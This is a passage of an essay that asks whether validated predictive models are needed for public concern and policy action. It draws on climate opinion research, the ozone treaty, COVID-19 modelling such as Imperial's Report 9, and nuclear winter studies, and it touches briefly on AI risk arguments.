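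Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, looked for the cause of these swings. They combined 74 national surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of concern. Pollsters word their questions differently, so the researchers compared each result only with earlier results for the same question. Suppose 40 per cent say yes to one question in January and 44 per cent in July, while a differently worded question gets 60 per cent in July and 54 per cent the next January. An index starting at 100 would rise by a tenth to 110, then fall by a tenth to 99.

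The team then tested whether concern changed with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, cues from politicians or campaigning by advocacy groups, accounting for the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Two cues from politicians had the strongest effects. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress called for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. It also fell when the economy did badly. Media coverage mattered, but it largely depended on what politicians did and how the economy was doing.

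In their 2012 summary, *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins explain that routine research papers had no effect on public concern about climate change, and that major reports and articles in popular science magazines had only a slight one. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* raised concern strongly, but only for about a year. Droughts, floods and heat waves had no effect on national opinion.

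These results are a serious problem for anyone who expects a better model to win over the public, but they are less conclusive than they look. Nine years of quarterly data provide only 36 observations, which is not many for separating so many influences. When the team added the previous quarter's concern to their calculation, no other factor remained statistically significant. They gave technical reasons for leaving it out, which may be sound, but the result depends on that choice. Politicians also talk more about an issue when voters already care about it, so public concern may have partly driven what politicians said.

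Another limitation matters more for Cowen's claim. The study compared quarters with more scientific news to quarters with less, but climate models existed throughout the period, so it could not test what would have happened without them. The models could have been necessary for public concern even if they don't explain why it rose and fell from quarter to quarter. They may also have affected the public through politicians, since Democrats in Congress were calling for action because of what climate scientists had told them.

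Later work mostly strengthens the case for political cues and weakens the case for the economy. A study in *Environmental Politics*, summarised by NCEL, a network of American state legislators, looked at how people's views changed between 2008 and 2011. The change was strongly correlated with changes in how their representative voted on the environment, and the researchers thought such cues explained the fall in concern better than the recession did. But a district's voting record can change because its voters replaced a Democrat with a Republican, in which case the voters' views may have changed first.

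Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 polls, some from as early as 1986, and found that doubts about climate science followed messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They argue that Republicans reacted against what Democrats were saying, and they ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to test whether the cues caused the doubts. Brulle's team found that Democrats' statements increased concern. Both findings can be true, because average concern can rise while Republicans become more sceptical. For example, if 40 per cent of people in each of two equally large parties are worried, and Democratic speeches raise the figure to 60 per cent among Democrats but lower it to 30 per cent among Republicans, average concern rises to 45 per cent.

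Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many of them reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. A general distrust of science would not explain this difference, but political coverage could, since politicians constantly argue about climate change in the news and rarely mention evolution. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, found something similar in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Party became a better predictor of concern over that period, and people seemed to divide along party lines only once they knew enough to recognise what their own side thought.

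The partisan division has kept growing. In 2001, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, 72 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans thought human pollution was the main cause of rising temperatures. In March 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 per cent, so the gap more than tripled over 25 years in which the forecasts were proving accurate. Nationally, 44 per cent of people worried a great deal about climate change, close to the record of 46 per cent, but only 6 per cent of Republicans did, the lowest share Gallup has ever found.

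Gallup also noticed that worry rose by at least five percentage points in each of the three years when a clear majority of people reported an unusually warm winter. That is some evidence against the finding that weather has no effect, but three years is a small sample, and two were 2016 and 2017, when Donald Trump was first running for president and taking office.

The Pew Research Center gets a lower figure for belief because it lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are not sure. In March, 48 per cent of Americans told Pew that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). The figure has stayed between 45 and 53 per cent since 2016. More educated Democrats are more likely to give this answer, but education makes no difference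 among Republicans.

Pew's survey also shows that belief and support for policy are only loosely connected. While 48 per cent of Americans accept the main conclusion of the climate models, 73 per cent want the United States to take part in international efforts on climate change. Among Republicans the figures are 21 and 54 per cent. Some people evidently support action without believing the science behind it, perhaps because they favour cleaner energy anyway or think warming is worth dealing with whatever its cause.

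### Policy without a refutation

American governments have never followed the models consistently. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that required emissions cuts from the United States but not from developing countries. Partisan division does not explain a unanimous vote. Senators could accept everything the modellers said about temperature and still object to the cost of the cuts or to who would pay.

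Twelve years later, the models helped change the law. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit pollution from vehicles once it finds that the pollution endangers public health or welfare. In 2009 the agency made that finding for greenhouse gases, relying on decades of climate research. This "endangerment finding" is good evidence for a modest version of the political claim, because the EPA could not regulate until it had a scientific case.

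Despite the scientific case for regulation, the EPA proposed in August 2025 to withdraw its endangerment finding, and on 12 February 2026 it repealed the finding and all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. PBS's *Trump, EPA's Zeldin announce end of scientific basis for U.S. action* (2026) called the repeal the president's most aggressive move yet against climate regulation. Chemnick's *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (2026) reported that it took effect on 20 April.

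The EPA's draft repeal attacked climate science, citing an Energy Department report by five critics of mainstream climate research, according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*. Other scientists accused the report of using evidence selectively, and a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law in setting up the group. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* quotes a climate scientist who thought officials left the report out of the final rule because they couldn't defend it in court. The final rule relies on legal arguments instead (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*). Trump still called climate change and the policies against it "a giant scam", but his officials reversed the policy without having to refute the models.

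The EPA also argued that cutting emissions from American vehicles would be "futile". Sixteen health and environmental groups dispute this in a petition described in Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The EPA's argument seems to depend on climate models rather than contradict them, because no one can say that a cut would make too little difference without some idea of how much difference emissions make.

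The rollback has since spread to power plants. In September 2026 the EPA repealed many of their carbon limits and proposed to withdraw the findings that support the rest, according to Mondaq's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) records that on 5 October the judges refused to suspend the February repeal while they consider the case against it, and that by late November they had not ruled on whether the repeal was lawful.

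A Republican administration made the decision to repeal, and only 31 per cent of Republicans told Pew that the federal government was doing too little about climate change. Among all Americans the figure was 60 per cent, so overall public opinion doesn't explain the repeal. Pressure from business doesn't explain it either, if *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, is right that industry largely did not want it.

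### Ozone: alarm before any damage

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a calculation about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realised that nothing in the lower air would destroy them, so they would drift up for years until strong ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine. The chlorine would then attack ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

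Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom may destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone. Molina and Rowland soon estimated that if production continued at the same rate, the world would eventually lose between 7 and 13 per cent of its ozone. More ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

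Nobody had observed any ozone loss, there had been no disaster, and television had no pictures of an ozone hole to show. Yet within a few years Americans had cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the usual accounts, though the recession of 1974 and 1975 may have contributed. Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer, stopped using CFCs in 1975, and the federal government banned nearly all CFC sprays in 1978.

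The public had a short causal story, from a can of deodorant to skin cancer, and could respond easily by switching to a roll-on or a pump spray. Manufacturers could fill their cans with propane or butane, which were cheaper than CFCs. Nobody who read about the greenhouse effect in 1974 could have given up petrol so easily. This difference in how easily people could switch is probably the main reason why the ozone calculation affected shopping within months while the greenhouse calculation had little effect for decades.

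Governments elsewhere had the same calculation and did much less. Britain and France had large CFC manufacturers, and in 1980 the European Community agreed only to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent and to stop building new CFC factories. Even the United States did little about CFCs in refrigerators and foam, which were harder to replace. As scientists came to understand the chemistry better, the threat appeared to shrink. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but in 1984 it expected only 2 to 4 per cent.

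In May 1985, three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. The modellers had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. These reactions turn harmless chlorine compounds into a form that destroys ozone once sunlight returns. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. According to the American Institute of Physics history, scientists could have found the hole years earlier if they had been looking for this kind of damage.

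The models correctly identified the cause of ozone loss but were badly wrong about how fast and where it would happen. An official who waited for reliable forecasts before acting would have felt more comfortable each year until 1984, while the ozone hole was growing. That is a strong argument against treating an uncertain forecast as a reason to wait. But the forecasts had been much higher in 1979, and if the hole had never appeared, people would now cite them as a false alarm.

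### Who or what produced the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole, and some blamed changes in the winds or in the sun's activity. A research aircraft flying into the hole that month found that ozone was low exactly where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, was high. The team announced its first results two weeks after the signing.

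Historical accounts differ on how much the ozone hole mattered. According to the American Institute of Physics history, strong public interest in the hole forced governments to respond. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the unexplained hole out of their discussions and worked from models of gradual, worldwide ozone loss. In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper came out, governments had already signed a general agreement in Vienna to protect the ozone layer.

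The two accounts are compatible. Colourful maps of missing ozone could make voters demand a treaty. But delegates needed a model to decide whether to freeze CFC production or halve it, because CFCs last for decades and chlorine would have kept building up in the air under a freeze. The model probably influenced the contents of the treaty more than the public's desire for one.

Industry's change of position also helped. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had fought regulation in the 1970s, but in 1986 it supported international limits. It thought it could develop substitutes within several years if customers had a reason to pay for them, and a treaty would stop foreign rivals from undercutting it with CFCs. President Reagan's economic advisers also concluded that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the controls would cost. That conclusion depended on a forecast of global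 ozone loss. Oil and coal companies had no such substitute to sell and paid for campaigns against climate regulation.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Neither case refutes the claim that people need a formal predictive model before they accept a danger. Manabe and Wetherald published their climate model 21 years before public concern about warming rose in the summer of 1988, and Molina and Rowland published their ozone work before consumers stopped buying hairspray. Both histories also fit Cowen's weaker standard, that there should be a model for people to look at, although very few members of the public looked at one.

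Cowen's stricter standard, that researchers should have tested the model against data, fits these cases much less well. The United States banned CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Americans became worried about global warming, and governments signed a treaty, while the IPCC still thought clear detection was years away. Cowen could reply that scientists had tested important parts of both models by then. For example, they had found chlorine monoxide in the upper atmosphere in 1976, and climate models could reproduce the seasons. That is reasonable, but it lowers the standard from a validated forecast to a forecast with some validated parts. It also matters which parts are validated, because finding chlorine monoxide confirmed a doubtful step in the ozone argument, and METR's tests of AI cannot do the same for the argument about loss of control.

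At almost every stage, a good model was not enough to secure public concern or policy action. For two decades, climate models did not make most Americans aware of the problem, let alone worried about it. Once people were aware, the models did not keep Republicans convinced or stop the EPA from withdrawing its rules. Even the ozone calculation, which quickly had an effect in America, left European policy almost unchanged for years.

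Climate change and ozone depletion may make models look more necessary than they are, because people do not need a scientist to tell them that a plague or a bomb can kill them. Carbon dioxide and CFCs are invisible, and nobody could have suspected either without physics or chemistry, so some scientific calculation was almost bound to come before public fear.

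## Pandemics: what models did before and during COVID-19

In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from plague areas wait a month before entering. In 1918 American cities closed schools, churches and theatres to slow the spread of influenza. Both happened before Kermack and McKendrick published their epidemic equations in 1927, so people can fear a plague, and governments can act drastically against one, without a formal predictive model. But Ragusa's rulers remembered the Black Death, and Americans in 1918 could see their neighbours dying. People might still need a model to prepare for a pandemic that hasn't started, or to act before many have died.

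### Fifteen years of warnings

From 2005, as bird flu killed dozens of people in Asia, researchers simulated how a new strain of influenza would spread through households, schools and workplaces. That November President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and got most of it. The simulations were at most one influence on him. That summer he had read John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic and told his staff the country needed a plan.

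The interest did not last. Federal grants that help American states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2020, even before adjusting for inflation.

The British government's first public risk register, in 2008, ranked pandemic influenza as the danger with the greatest likely impact. The 2017 edition allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, but only about 100 from a new infectious disease other than flu. In 2016 about 950 people rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and the organisers concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. By June 2020 the government had completed only 8 of their 22 recommendations.

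The models had also left out an important option, the long-term suppression of a pandemic. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, had written some of the influenza simulations. They tested measures that planners considered feasible, such as isolating the sick and briefly closing some schools, which were meant to flatten the peak while society carried on more or less as usual. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he told the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he couldn't recall policymakers ever discussing long-term suppression before 2020.

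Public concern rose and fell with outbreaks. In November 2014, after Ebola had killed thousands of people in West Africa and two in the United States, 17 per cent of Americans told Gallup that it was the country's most urgent health problem. A year later almost nobody did. Scientists remained at least as worried about the next epidemic. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect". Yet the business and political leaders surveyed for the World Economic Forum's January 2020 report did not put infectious disease among the ten most likely global risks.

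### From one case to most of the population

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is how many people each infected person infects while everyone is still susceptible. It equals β, the rate of spread in the epidemic equations, divided by γ, the rate of recovery. If β is 0.25 and γ is 0.1, R₀ is 2.5. One case then leads to 2.5 more, those lead to 6.25, and the tenth round of infection produces about 9,500. If each round takes six and a half days, ten rounds take a little over two months.

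Once only 40 per cent of people are still susceptible, each case infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 person on average, and the epidemic stops growing. By then 60 per cent have caught the disease, but so many are infectious at that point that it keeps spreading for a while. The share who have caught it by the end, z, is the solution of

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

which is 89 per cent when R₀ is 2.5.

If people halve their contacts from the start and never go back to normal, each case infects 1.25 others, the tenth round produces about 9 new cases instead of 9,500, and 37 per cent of people eventually catch the disease. A wrong assumption about behaviour can therefore affect the forecast far more than a small error in the biology.

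The Imperial College Covid-19 response team made the most famous COVID forecast in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce Covid-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), usually called Report 9. The team estimated that if nobody did anything about the virus, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Its model simulated individual people in their homes, schools and workplaces, but simple multiplication gives a similar answer. In the simulation 81 per cent of people caught the virus, and the team assumed that about 0.9 per cent of those infected would die. For a population of 66 million, that comes to about 480,000 deaths. Neil Ferguson, who led the team, says that a much simpler model later gave almost the same results for the UK.

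### Measurements and guesses

Cowen had cited COVID as an example of a danger whose models researchers tested against data. That was true of some parts of the models. Studies later estimated that about 1 per cent of infected people died in Britain's first wave, close to Report 9's figure. The report's team put the doubling time for cases at 3.8 to 5 days. Ferguson later put the true figure at 3.7 to 4.2 days in a further statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

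Other assumptions were less accurate. The team expected 4.4 per cent of infected people to need hospital treatment, but the true share was nearer 3 per cent. It also assumed that young children caught the virus as easily as adults. They did not, so the team probably overestimated the benefit of closing primary schools. These errors did not change the main conclusion. Halving the assumed death rate would have halved the forecast to 255,000 deaths, which would still have been a catastrophe, and patients would still have needed far more beds than the hospitals had.

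The figures for behaviour were based on much less evidence. For a paper in early March, Ferguson had to estimate how much closing pubs, restaurants, cinemas and stadiums would reduce transmission. After a quick search for studies of how people spend their time, he estimated that these places accounted for 5.3 per cent of the hours people spent outside home, school and work. He guessed that crowding made each of those hours three times as risky, so closing the venues would cut transmission outside home, school and work by about 16 per cent. Anyone could inspect and change this calculation, but it depended on his guess about crowding.

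Report 9 did not account for people voluntarily changing their behaviour, because nobody had a validated model of how they would. Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley had tried to account for this a few days earlier. In his paper, frightened people cut their contacts once hospitals were overwhelmed, which partly suppressed the epidemic but prolonged it to as long as 18 months, with between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson thought past epidemics gave no reason to expect one that long, and later waves in other countries were mostly consistent with his view.

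The government's modelling committee checked its results mainly by asking several university teams to work independently and comparing their answers. This is a good way to catch a programming error, but it can't catch a mistake that every team makes. For example, no model used before the lockdown explicitly represented the spread of the virus in care homes, where many people later died.

### What changed ministers' minds

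| 2020 | Evidence and forecasts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | | China locks down Wuhan |
| 11 February | Imperial publishes its first estimate of the death rate | |
| 21 February | Italy finds a cluster of cases in Lombardy | Local authorities order people to stay at home |
| 2 March | British modellers warn of over 500,000 deaths | Boris Johnson chairs the UK's crisis committee for the first time |
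| 9 March | | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 13 March | UK advisers realise there may be thousands of new cases a day | The UK advises people with symptoms to isolate for at least a week |
| 16 March | Imperial publishes Report 9 | The UK and US governments advise people to avoid gatherings |
| 23 March | UK cases are doubling every three to four days | The UK locks down |

British ministers did little for weeks after advisers told them that, in a reasonable worst case, 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus. According to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reprints the Inquiry's executive summary, ministers didn't appreciate that this case was becoming more likely. The Inquiry called February "a lost month". Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists* describes the modelling committee's warning of 2 March, which gave much the same death toll as Report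 9 did two weeks later.

Scientific caution also caused delays. Ferguson complained that official committees wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups before confirming a figure. Imperial published its first estimate of the death rate on 11 February, but the modelling committee did not include one in its consensus statement until March. Cowen asks for this sort of checking. When cases double every four days, they multiply almost fortyfold during a delay of about three weeks.

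The models may even have encouraged ministers to wait. Officials had asked modellers how to flatten the epidemic's peak, and the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, had been studying that question. Restrictions flatten the peak best if they start fairly late, because if they are too strong or start too early, the epidemic returns when they end, possibly in winter. Officials should have asked how to suppress the virus, for which starting restrictions earlier is always better.

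On 10 March Ferguson asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He thought they were treating the projections as something that wouldn't really happen. Three days later, he asked the health service's representatives at SAGE whether hospitals could cope under any of the plans to flatten the peak. They said no, which was the first time he had heard them say so formally. SAGE also learned that day that there were several times more cases than it had thought. Over the following weekend, ministers began to move towards suppression.

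Report 9 appeared at 5pm on Monday, 16 March, and Ferguson says that the UK had "fundamentally" made its decision the day before. Critics blame him for the lockdown, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the dates support him. Publishing the report therefore can't have caused the change of policy. The calculations behind it probably contributed, because his team had sent slides comparing the two strategies for a meeting of senior ministers on the Sunday. The calculations had an effect once hospital data suggested that the worst case was happening and the health service admitted it couldn't cope.

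Britain might well have locked down eventually without a model, as its hospitals filled up. On 23 March fewer than 300 people had died, but London's intensive care units were on course to be full within ten days. Because infected people take a week or two to fall seriously ill, a government that waited for full wards would have acted too late for those infected in the meantime. In a fast epidemic, a model can give earlier warning than hospitals can, though by 23 March ministers also had Italy's example to warn them.

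Evidence from abroad changed the modellers' minds too. Ferguson had at first doubted that China's restrictions could make cases fall. He accepted that they could after seeing the Chinese data in February. After northern Italy imposed such restrictions, he also accepted that a country like Britain could do so. He could use his simulation to estimate what would happen if people cut their contacts by 75 per cent, but not to predict whether they would comply.

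The forecast had a more visible effect in the United States. On 24 March Donald Trump said he hoped to reopen the country by Easter. Five days later he extended the federal guidelines to the end of April and told reporters that 2.2 million people could have died if the country had done nothing. But he also talked about the body bags he had seen on television at Elmhurst Hospital in Queens, near where he grew up, so even in this case it is hard to separate the model's influence from that of the pictures.

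### Why people stayed at home

In the first half of February, 36 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they were worried about themselves or a family member catching the virus. Between 2 and 13 March, before Report 9 came out, the figure was 60 per cent. The rise coincided with the outbreak in Italy, the first American deaths and the events of 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, the actor Tom Hanks announced that he was infected and the National Basketball Association suspended its season. Newspapers had already printed other worst-case forecasts by then, so the timing rules out Report 9 as a cause of the rise but doesn't rule out other models.

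People also acted on their fear. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used mobile phone location data to count visits to more than two million American businesses that spring and to estimate how much of the collapse in visits was due to stay-at-home orders. They compared similar businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a boundary where the rules differed. In the Quad Cities, for example, Illinois had an order and Iowa, just across the Mississippi, did not. Simply comparing states with and without orders would have been misleading, because governors were more likely to issue orders where the virus was spreading fast and people were already frightened.

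Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, but lockdown orders explained only 7. The fall began before the orders and was larger in counties with more COVID deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade, which looks more like fear of infection than obedience. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about as much as the orders had reduced them. According to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, the results were similar whether the neighbouring counties compared had issued orders at different times or some had never issued one.

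The method could underestimate the effect of the orders. If people in Iowa became more cautious because they heard that Illinois had closed down, the comparison would count their caution as voluntary. The orders also affected where people spent money more than how much they went out, moving customers from restaurants and bars to grocery shops.

This is strong evidence that most people did not wait for the law, but much weaker evidence about what frightened them. Everyone in the Quad Cities could hear the same national forecasts, so comparing the two sides of the river can't measure a forecast's effect. People stayed at home more in counties where more people had died, and local deaths explain that more naturally than Report 9, which gave one figure for the whole country. But fewer than 100 Americans had died by 16 March, and people were already avoiding shops in places with no deaths, so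 they must have been reacting to what they expected to happen. Phone records can't show whether they got that expectation from a model, the news from Italy or a basketball league.

The American result also matters for a dispute in Britain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020 to locking down a week too late. This is 48 per cent of the total, according to the executive summary reprinted by East Devon Watch. The estimate comes from modelling by Ferguson's team. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two critics of lockdowns, accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact.

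The critics have a point, because the Inquiry wrote that modelling "has established" the figure of 23,000 lives, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Britain had locked down on 16 March. If most people were going to stay at home anyway, a compulsory order would also have added less than it seems. Still, simple arithmetic supports the Inquiry's conclusion that locking down earlier would have prevented many deaths. With cases doubling every four days, stopping their growth a week earlier would have left fewer than a third as many infections and cut deaths by about 70 per cent, well above the Inquiry's estimate. An earlier lockdown would almost certainly have saved many lives, though nobody can say exactly how many.

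### Trust in models afterwards

Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would do anything about the epidemic, so it isn't fair to compare it with the actual toll and call the modellers alarmist, as many people later did. A forecast that depends on people ignoring it is also hard to test, but Bulgaria provides a rough check. It had lifted most of its restrictions by the autumn of 2020, and Ferguson notes that 0.25 per cent of its population died in November and December, followed by another 0.2 per cent the next spring. The same total share of Britain's population would be about 300,000 people. Bulgaria's hospitals were weaker than Britain's, but its people were also frightened and changed their behaviour, so half a million deaths in an unchecked British epidemic does not look absurd.

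Officials became more sceptical of the models and felt freer to disregard them, even though the models and data had improved. In December 2021, less than two years after the first lockdown, British modellers published scenarios for the Omicron variant in which deaths in England peaked at between 600 and 6,000 a day without further restrictions. Johnson's government decided not to add any, and deaths peaked at fewer than 300 a day. Ministers were right partly by luck, because Omicron turned out to be milder than earlier variants. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged that the consequences would have been disastrous if it had been as severe.

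The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in autumn 2023, then rose to 76 per cent a year later. Republicans accounted for most of the decline. Pew asked about scientists in general, so failed or misunderstood forecasts can explain only part of the decline. Arguments over masks, vaccines and school closures must have mattered too.

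### The return of neglect

After COVID, a pandemic was no longer a speculative danger, yet some governments soon lost interest again. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million, although such vaccines had been among the first to work against COVID. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. The WHO, short of money, had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. Britain did more to prepare. In 2025 it promised £1 billion for a new biosecurity centre and held its largest pandemic exercise so far.

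In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on how to prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the products made from them. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Negotiators did not finish it in time for the WHO's annual assembly in May 2026. They are now aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

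The negotiators are preparing for the next pandemic without waiting for a better forecast. The WHO's director-general calls it "a matter of when, not if", and the negotiators disagree about who will benefit from the preparations. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want anonymous access to the genetic sequences of new germs. Poorer countries fear they would hand over the data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines that companies develop from it.

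## Nuclear war, nuclear power and asteroids: when models and the public parted

Ragusa's rulers could remember the Black Death, but nobody alive has seen a full-scale nuclear war or a giant asteroid impact. Either could come much closer to ending civilisation than COVID did. Americans feared nuclear war long before anyone calculated that its smoke might cause a global famine. They have never worried much about asteroids, although no other danger on that scale has a better model.

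### Protest before nuclear winter

After Hiroshima, people didn't need a predictive model to believe that one bomb could destroy a city. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew fell ill and one man died. Within eighteen months about 30 million Japanese had signed petitions against such weapons. The Museum of the City of New York's *Nuclear Disarmament* dates the start of a widespread peace movement to the 1957 meeting where American activists founded the campaign group SANE.

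The chemist Linus Pauling estimated the harm from fallout by multiplying a tiny risk per person by the world's population, and predicted many thousands of cancers and birth defects. Government scientists thought the doses were too small to matter much. Neither side calculated that fallout would end humanity. The public got that idea mainly from fiction, especially Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957).

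The largest protests came a generation later, when a campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, voters backed a freeze that autumn in nine of the ten states that held a referendum, and polls in 1983 found 72 per cent support, much the same as the year before.

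When the nuclear freeze movement began, nobody had published a model of nuclear winter or had a validated model of how likely a nuclear war was. Experts did have models of the damage, and a 1979 study for Congress estimated that a Soviet attack could kill as many as 160 million Americans. The movement therefore shows that people can become concerned without a model of extinction or of the probability of war. It doesn't show that they would have protested against a weapon that had never been detonated.

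### What the nuclear winter model computed

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests would darken the sky after a nuclear war. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, calculated how this would affect temperatures. Their paper, *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* in December 1983.

They began with an imagined war, estimated what would burn and how much smoke it would make, and then calculated how much sunlight the smoke would block. A simplified version of the last step is

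share of sunlight reaching the ground = e^(−τ)

where τ is the weight of soot above each square metre multiplied by the area of light that a gram of soot absorbs. Suppose fires spread 150 million tonnes of soot evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. That is about 0.6 grams per square metre, and if each gram absorbs the light falling on 5 square metres, τ is 3 and only 5 per cent of the sunlight gets through. With a tenth as much soot, 74 per cent gets through. The answer depends enormously on how much soot reaches the upper air and stays there.

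In the TTAPS baseline scenario, a 5,000-megaton war lowered the temperature on land to about −20 °C after a month and kept it below normal for most of a year. Even a 100-megaton attack on cities produced severe cooling, because cities contain so much fuel.

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes criticisms of the TTAPS model. Like Manabe and Wetherald's early climate model, TTAPS represented a single column of air, so it had no winds to bring warmth from the oceans. It also dealt crudely with rain, which washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere. Researchers soon built three-dimensional models, and many of these predicted less cooling. The journalist Andrew Revkin told The World (2016) that the theory became "more like 'nuclear autumn'". Studies in the early 1990s still found that land would cool by 10 to 20 °C, and one from 2007, which assumed 150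 million tonnes of soot, found that the world would cool by 7 or 8 °C for years. Such cooling could be deadly, because farmers can lose a harvest to a much smaller drop in temperature.

The sharpest recent dispute is about a smaller war, between India and Pakistan. One team found that such a war would cool the world by 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C after several years. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. The two teams disagreed about how much flammable material a city contains and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm, which can lift soot above the rain clouds. As with Carlsmith's six steps, most of the disagreement was about inputs that nobody has observed.

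Real fires provide a partial check on nuclear winter models. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming in South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, but the smoke stayed too low to have that effect. In 2017 smoke from Canadian wildfires did rise into the stratosphere, which confirmed that soot can do so when sunlight heats it. The smoke reached 23 kilometres, and some of it stayed up for more than eight months. Neither case shows how smoke from a burning city would behave.

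The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee review for Congress, offers no temperature forecast of its own because the committee ran no models. The committee criticises older studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of warheads, far more than today's arsenals would allow, and asks modelling groups to run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do. In Ross's reading of the research (*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025), scientists agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet but disagree about whether it would get there.

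Ross also notices that university scientists tend to predict severe cooling while scientists at the weapons laboratories doubt it, and he suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their judgement. He may be partly right, but an internal 1983 study from Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30 °C, according to a National Security Archive account reprinted in Portside (2024). A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027. After more than forty years of work, nuclear winter is still a formal predictive model of which only some parts have been validated.

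### Whether nuclear winter changed minds

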